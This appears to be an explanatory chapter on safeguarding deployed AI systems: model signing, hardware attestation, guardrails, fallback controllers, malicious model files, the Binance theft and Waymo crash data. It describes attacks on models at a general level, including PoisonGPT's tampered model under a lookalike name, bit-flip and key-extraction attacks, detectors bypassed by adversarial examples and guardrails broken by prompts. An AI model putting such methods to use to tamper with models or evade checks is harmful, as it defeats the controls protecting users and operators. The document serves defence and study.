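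Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many useful tasks anyone can write a specification for. If the text assistant writes a program to tidy a user's files, a gatekeeper could require a proof that the program never touches anything outside one folder. But nobody knows what proof to require when the same user asks whether to stop taking a medicine.

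## Integrity checks and evidence from deployed systems

A certificate is no use to an operator running a different model from the one the verifier checked. Integrity checks guard against this, and they work for a network of any size because they treat the model as a file. Other safeguards limit the damage when the right model fails on an untested input.

### What a signature check proves

The parcel depot's fingerprint was a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight changes the code completely, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same code. The depot could trust the recorded fingerprint because its own staff had made it. But OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, points out that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it. The deploying team also has to know whose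 fingerprint to trust.

Digital signatures solve this. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a tool that signs models of any size and format. The check, which the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* describes, works roughly as follows:

1. The developer hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes.
2. The user's computer checks that the signature is valid and comes from the identity the user expects.
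3. The computer hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the signed list.
4. If the developer used the signing service Sigstore, the computer also checks that a public log contains a record of the signing. Nobody can quietly remove entries from this log, so a developer can search it for signatures that someone else made in the developer's name.

If every step succeeds, the files are the ones the holder of that identity signed. The check would detect later edits like Astra's six changed weights, but not a backdoor added before signing, such as one from poisoned training data.

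The user also has to know whose signature to expect. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security edited an open language model to give a false answer about the first moon landing. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a public repository, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI. Google (2023) argued that signatures make such attacks detectable, because a tampered model either fails the check or can be traced to whoever signed it. But a user who overlooked the missing letter would still trust a model with a valid signature from "EleuterAI".

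Google also acknowledged that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model, and recommended adding SLSA, a specification for recording how software was built. For a model, the record could list the training data, the code and any model the developer started from, with a hash for each. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry coalition CoSAI, works towards tamper-proof records of this kind, and *From Model to Trust* (2025), a SciPy conference talk, extends signing to datasets. These records are most useful after someone finds a problem, such as poisoned data in a dataset, because companies can then look up which of their models were trained on it. The records would not have revealed the poisoned data earlier, because a hash doesn't show whether a document is poisoned.

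### Checking the running machine

A signature check covers the file on disk. To find out what a distant computer is actually running, a customer needs hardware attestation. A security chip in the computer holds a number $r$. Each time the computer loads a component $c$, such as the operating system or the model's weights, it hashes the component and the chip updates

$$r \leftarrow H\big(r \,\|\, H(c)\big),$$

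where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two codes end to end. No program can set $r$ to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every component and on their order. The customer then sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with $r$, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops a dishonest operator from replaying an old answer. If $r$ matches the value that the approved components would produce, the computer loaded those components and nothing else.

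The chip records what the computer loaded, so $r$ stays the same if someone later alters the weights in memory. In *GPUHammer* (2025), researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits in a graphics processor's memory by running their own program on the same processor. One flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips. An operator can also hash the weights in memory at intervals, though an attacker could still act between checks.

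Attestation also depends on the secrecy of the chip's key. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers with physical access to servers used equipment costing less than \$1,000 to extract secret keys and forge attestations. Attestation is therefore more reliable for detecting tampering by a remote intruder than by the machine's owner.

### Weaknesses in current cryptography

All these checks assume that nobody can forge a signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement, published by Anthropic (2026), names no algorithms or methods and describes the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public.

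Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on model files. If they do, an attacker who rediscovered them might be able to sign a tampered model in its developer's name, and the file would pass the signature check. Comparing the file with a hash from a trusted source would still reveal the tampering, as long as the hash function is sound.

The remedy is to move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic says they use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The two companies now plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), published three days earlier, eight companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft backed the US government's call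 for everyone to move faster.

The change is fairly easy for model files. A signature under one of the new standards takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type, but this hardly matters for a file of many gigabytes. Developers will have to sign old models again, though, because an older-type signature from 2025 will provide little assurance once people can forge signatures of that type. Attestation will probably take longer to fix, since some security chips have the older algorithms built in.

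### Limits around the model

An operator can keep a system away from inputs it may not handle. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected water on a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo narrowed the operating domain the same day, changing its maps and weather rules to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It did this before it had a final fix for the driving software.

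Waymo took a similar step in November 2026. After 11 cases of robotaxis driving into closed freeway lanes, it recalled 4,488 vehicles and kept them off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The company imposed both restrictions only after its cars had encountered the hazard each was meant to avoid.

An operator can try to guard against dangers that nobody has listed by detecting unfamiliar inputs. The simplest detector flags an input when the classifier's confidence is low. Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar photographs, the detector missed 34.7% of photographs from a different collection, and their improved version missed 4.3%.

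Even the better figure can mean too many false alarms in practice. If one picture in 10,000 at the depot is unfamiliar, a detector with those error rates would raise more than 500 false alarms for every unfamiliar picture it caught. Such a detector also offers little protection against attackers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten published detectors.

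A fallback controller needs no judgement about which inputs are strange. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha proposed letting a complicated controller run a machine while a simple, well-understood one stands by to take over. Imagine a warehouse truck that a neural network drives at up to 2 metres per second. The brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, and they take half a second to respond. The truck therefore stops within

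$$2 \times 0.5 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 1} = 3 \text{ metres}.$$

If a separate device brakes whenever an obstacle is 3 metres ahead, the truck will not hit anything that stands still in its path, whatever the network does. This guarantee holds for every input to the network, but it depends on the distance sensor, the brakes and the speed limiter. The approach also needs a safe state to fall back to. Stopping is safe for a truck in a warehouse but not for a car in the middle lane of a freeway.

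Permission limits work similarly. If a separate program limits an AI agent's spending to \$5,000 a day, and the agent can't change that program, no prompt can make the agent lose more than that in a day.

Human review is the most flexible safeguard, but people are slow. A service with a million exchanges a day that flagged 0.05% of them, as Anthropic's latest classifiers did, would have 500 to review each day, which would take about 42 hours at five minutes each. People also stop paying attention. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American insurers, notes that drivers who have to supervise a partly automated car tire of the monotony, and many trust the technology too much.

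### Monitoring and updating

Attackers study safeguards and adapt. NIST advises operators to use "red teams" that constantly look for new attacks, to update guardrails after each discovery, and to plan how to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. NIST cites Vassilev's theorem as the reason, but the long record of successful attacks is a better reason for this advice.

Vassilev says the aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. In attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, finding a serious weakness took an average of 27 hours for the first design and 100 hours for the exchange classifier. At an assumed \$100 an hour, those times give rough costs of \$2,700 and \$10,000, which would deter a casual attacker but not a group that hopes to steal millions. Attackers also pay only once, because they can reuse or sell a working prompt until the operator blocks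 it, so updating the guardrails quickly matters as much as making them strong.

Defenders have to keep working, but some of the work can be automated. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* quotes Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, who wants every model update, prompt change or reconfigured agent to trigger a test against a set of stored attacks. This is a good way to notice that an old weakness has returned, but it won't find new ones. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences they studied, which the developers had tested largely on stored attacks.

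Updates also weaken the statistical evidence gathered so far. By the $3/p$ rule, a company that releases a new version every week would need about 1.6 million tests a year to get fresh evidence that each version's failure rate is below one in 10,000. It could reuse older results after a small change, but it would have to explain why the change can't affect them. Vassilev accepts that the approach may be expensive and will provide only partial security.

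### Harmful files on public repositories

A tampered model file can harm the computer that loads it, regardless of how the model answers. Many developers store models in Python's pickle format, which can hold instructions as well as numbers, and the computer runs those instructions as it loads the file. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained working malicious code. One opened a connection that let an outsider control the user's computer. A year later, another company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models on Hugging Face in deliberately damaged files. The harmful instructions came before the damaged part, so they ran before loading failed. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either file.

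A newer format, safetensors, holds only data and closes this route. A safetensors file can still contain backdoored weights, which a scanner that looks for malicious code will not find. Signing is also spreading, and the security company HiddenLayer names NVIDIA's model catalogue as an early adopter. But the people who uploaded the malicious files could have signed them too, so a signature helps only users who have reason to trust the signer. The number of harmful files reported is a minimum, because it excludes any that scanners missed.

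### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about \$6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. Binance published its own account a few days later. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its \$6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the five months of preparation.

The attack on Binance began in June, when an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement. The engineer ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, a popular program for installing software, according to *It Turns Out Binance's \$6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets. In September they offered another engineer a job at a company that didn't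 exist and sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that approves withdrawals and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

People disagree about how much AI mattered. The engineer's mistake in June was to install a fake program, which people did long before AI coding tools existed, although Landymore's headline blames coding with AI. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new step was using the victim's own AI, and that none of the others "required a model". Other experts think the thieves may have used AI to research targets and deceive employees. Constantin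 (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record \$6bn Binance theft*, stresses that nobody has confirmed this assessment.

Segal's narrower claim fits the published facts best, though thieves can use AI for a step that doesn't require it. It is also unclear how much the internal tool helped people who already controlled an engineer's computer. The accounts describe the thieves using the tool and don't mention any change to its weights. If the thieves left the weights alone, the model would have passed a signature check throughout. Tighter permissions for the tool and a withdrawal cap that the stolen credentials couldn't lift would each have been more useful. Human reviewers would have had only four minutes to react.

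Segal also explains that companies may hear of such break-ins late because an employee who runs a suspicious file during a secret job interview has a personal reason not to report it. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but the same incentive exists at any company and makes public records of incidents incomplete.

### 271 million driverless miles

Driverless cars provide the largest public body of evidence about an AI system in physical use. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo had earlier reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so the fleet probably passed 275 million in early July. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers.

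The estimate of the required distance assumed no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts too. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and any further deaths would raise it more. The fleet's record on deaths is therefore inconclusive.

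The evidence about injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities:

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Anyone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

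In the first row, the Waymo cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. That gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but it could result from a poor comparison. Waymo weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the last row, it also raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The human figures leave out freeways, so the comparison doesn't cover freeway driving.

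IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven fewer miles.

The researchers had to read the crash reports and judge which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes across all companies. Their paper, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method "unsustainable" as fleets grow. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

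### What the crash rates leave out

In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* points out that incidents like this, in which the car doesn't hit anything, rarely appear in the data that companies must report to the government.

The same is true of a car that passes a stopped school bus while children are getting off. Waymo recalled its software for this in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would drive on while its lights were still flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, the millions of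 miles driven before that release could not have revealed it.

Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025 and believed they now handled school buses better than human drivers. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district counted five more incidents that month after Waymo announced the update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

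That doesn't prove the fix failed, because the period after it was longer and a growing fleet passes more buses. NHTSA hasn't published the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of the software, and each new version starts with no miles of its own. At 4 million miles a week, a version would have to drive for about three and a half weeks without a serious injury to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers on that measure. To show the same for deaths, it would have to drive for more than a year without one, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

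The miles driven are also weak evidence about attacks, because they come from ordinary traffic. If a certain sticker on a road sign would make the cars speed up, but nobody has yet put one there, the crash rates would be the same as if the cars didn't have this weakness.
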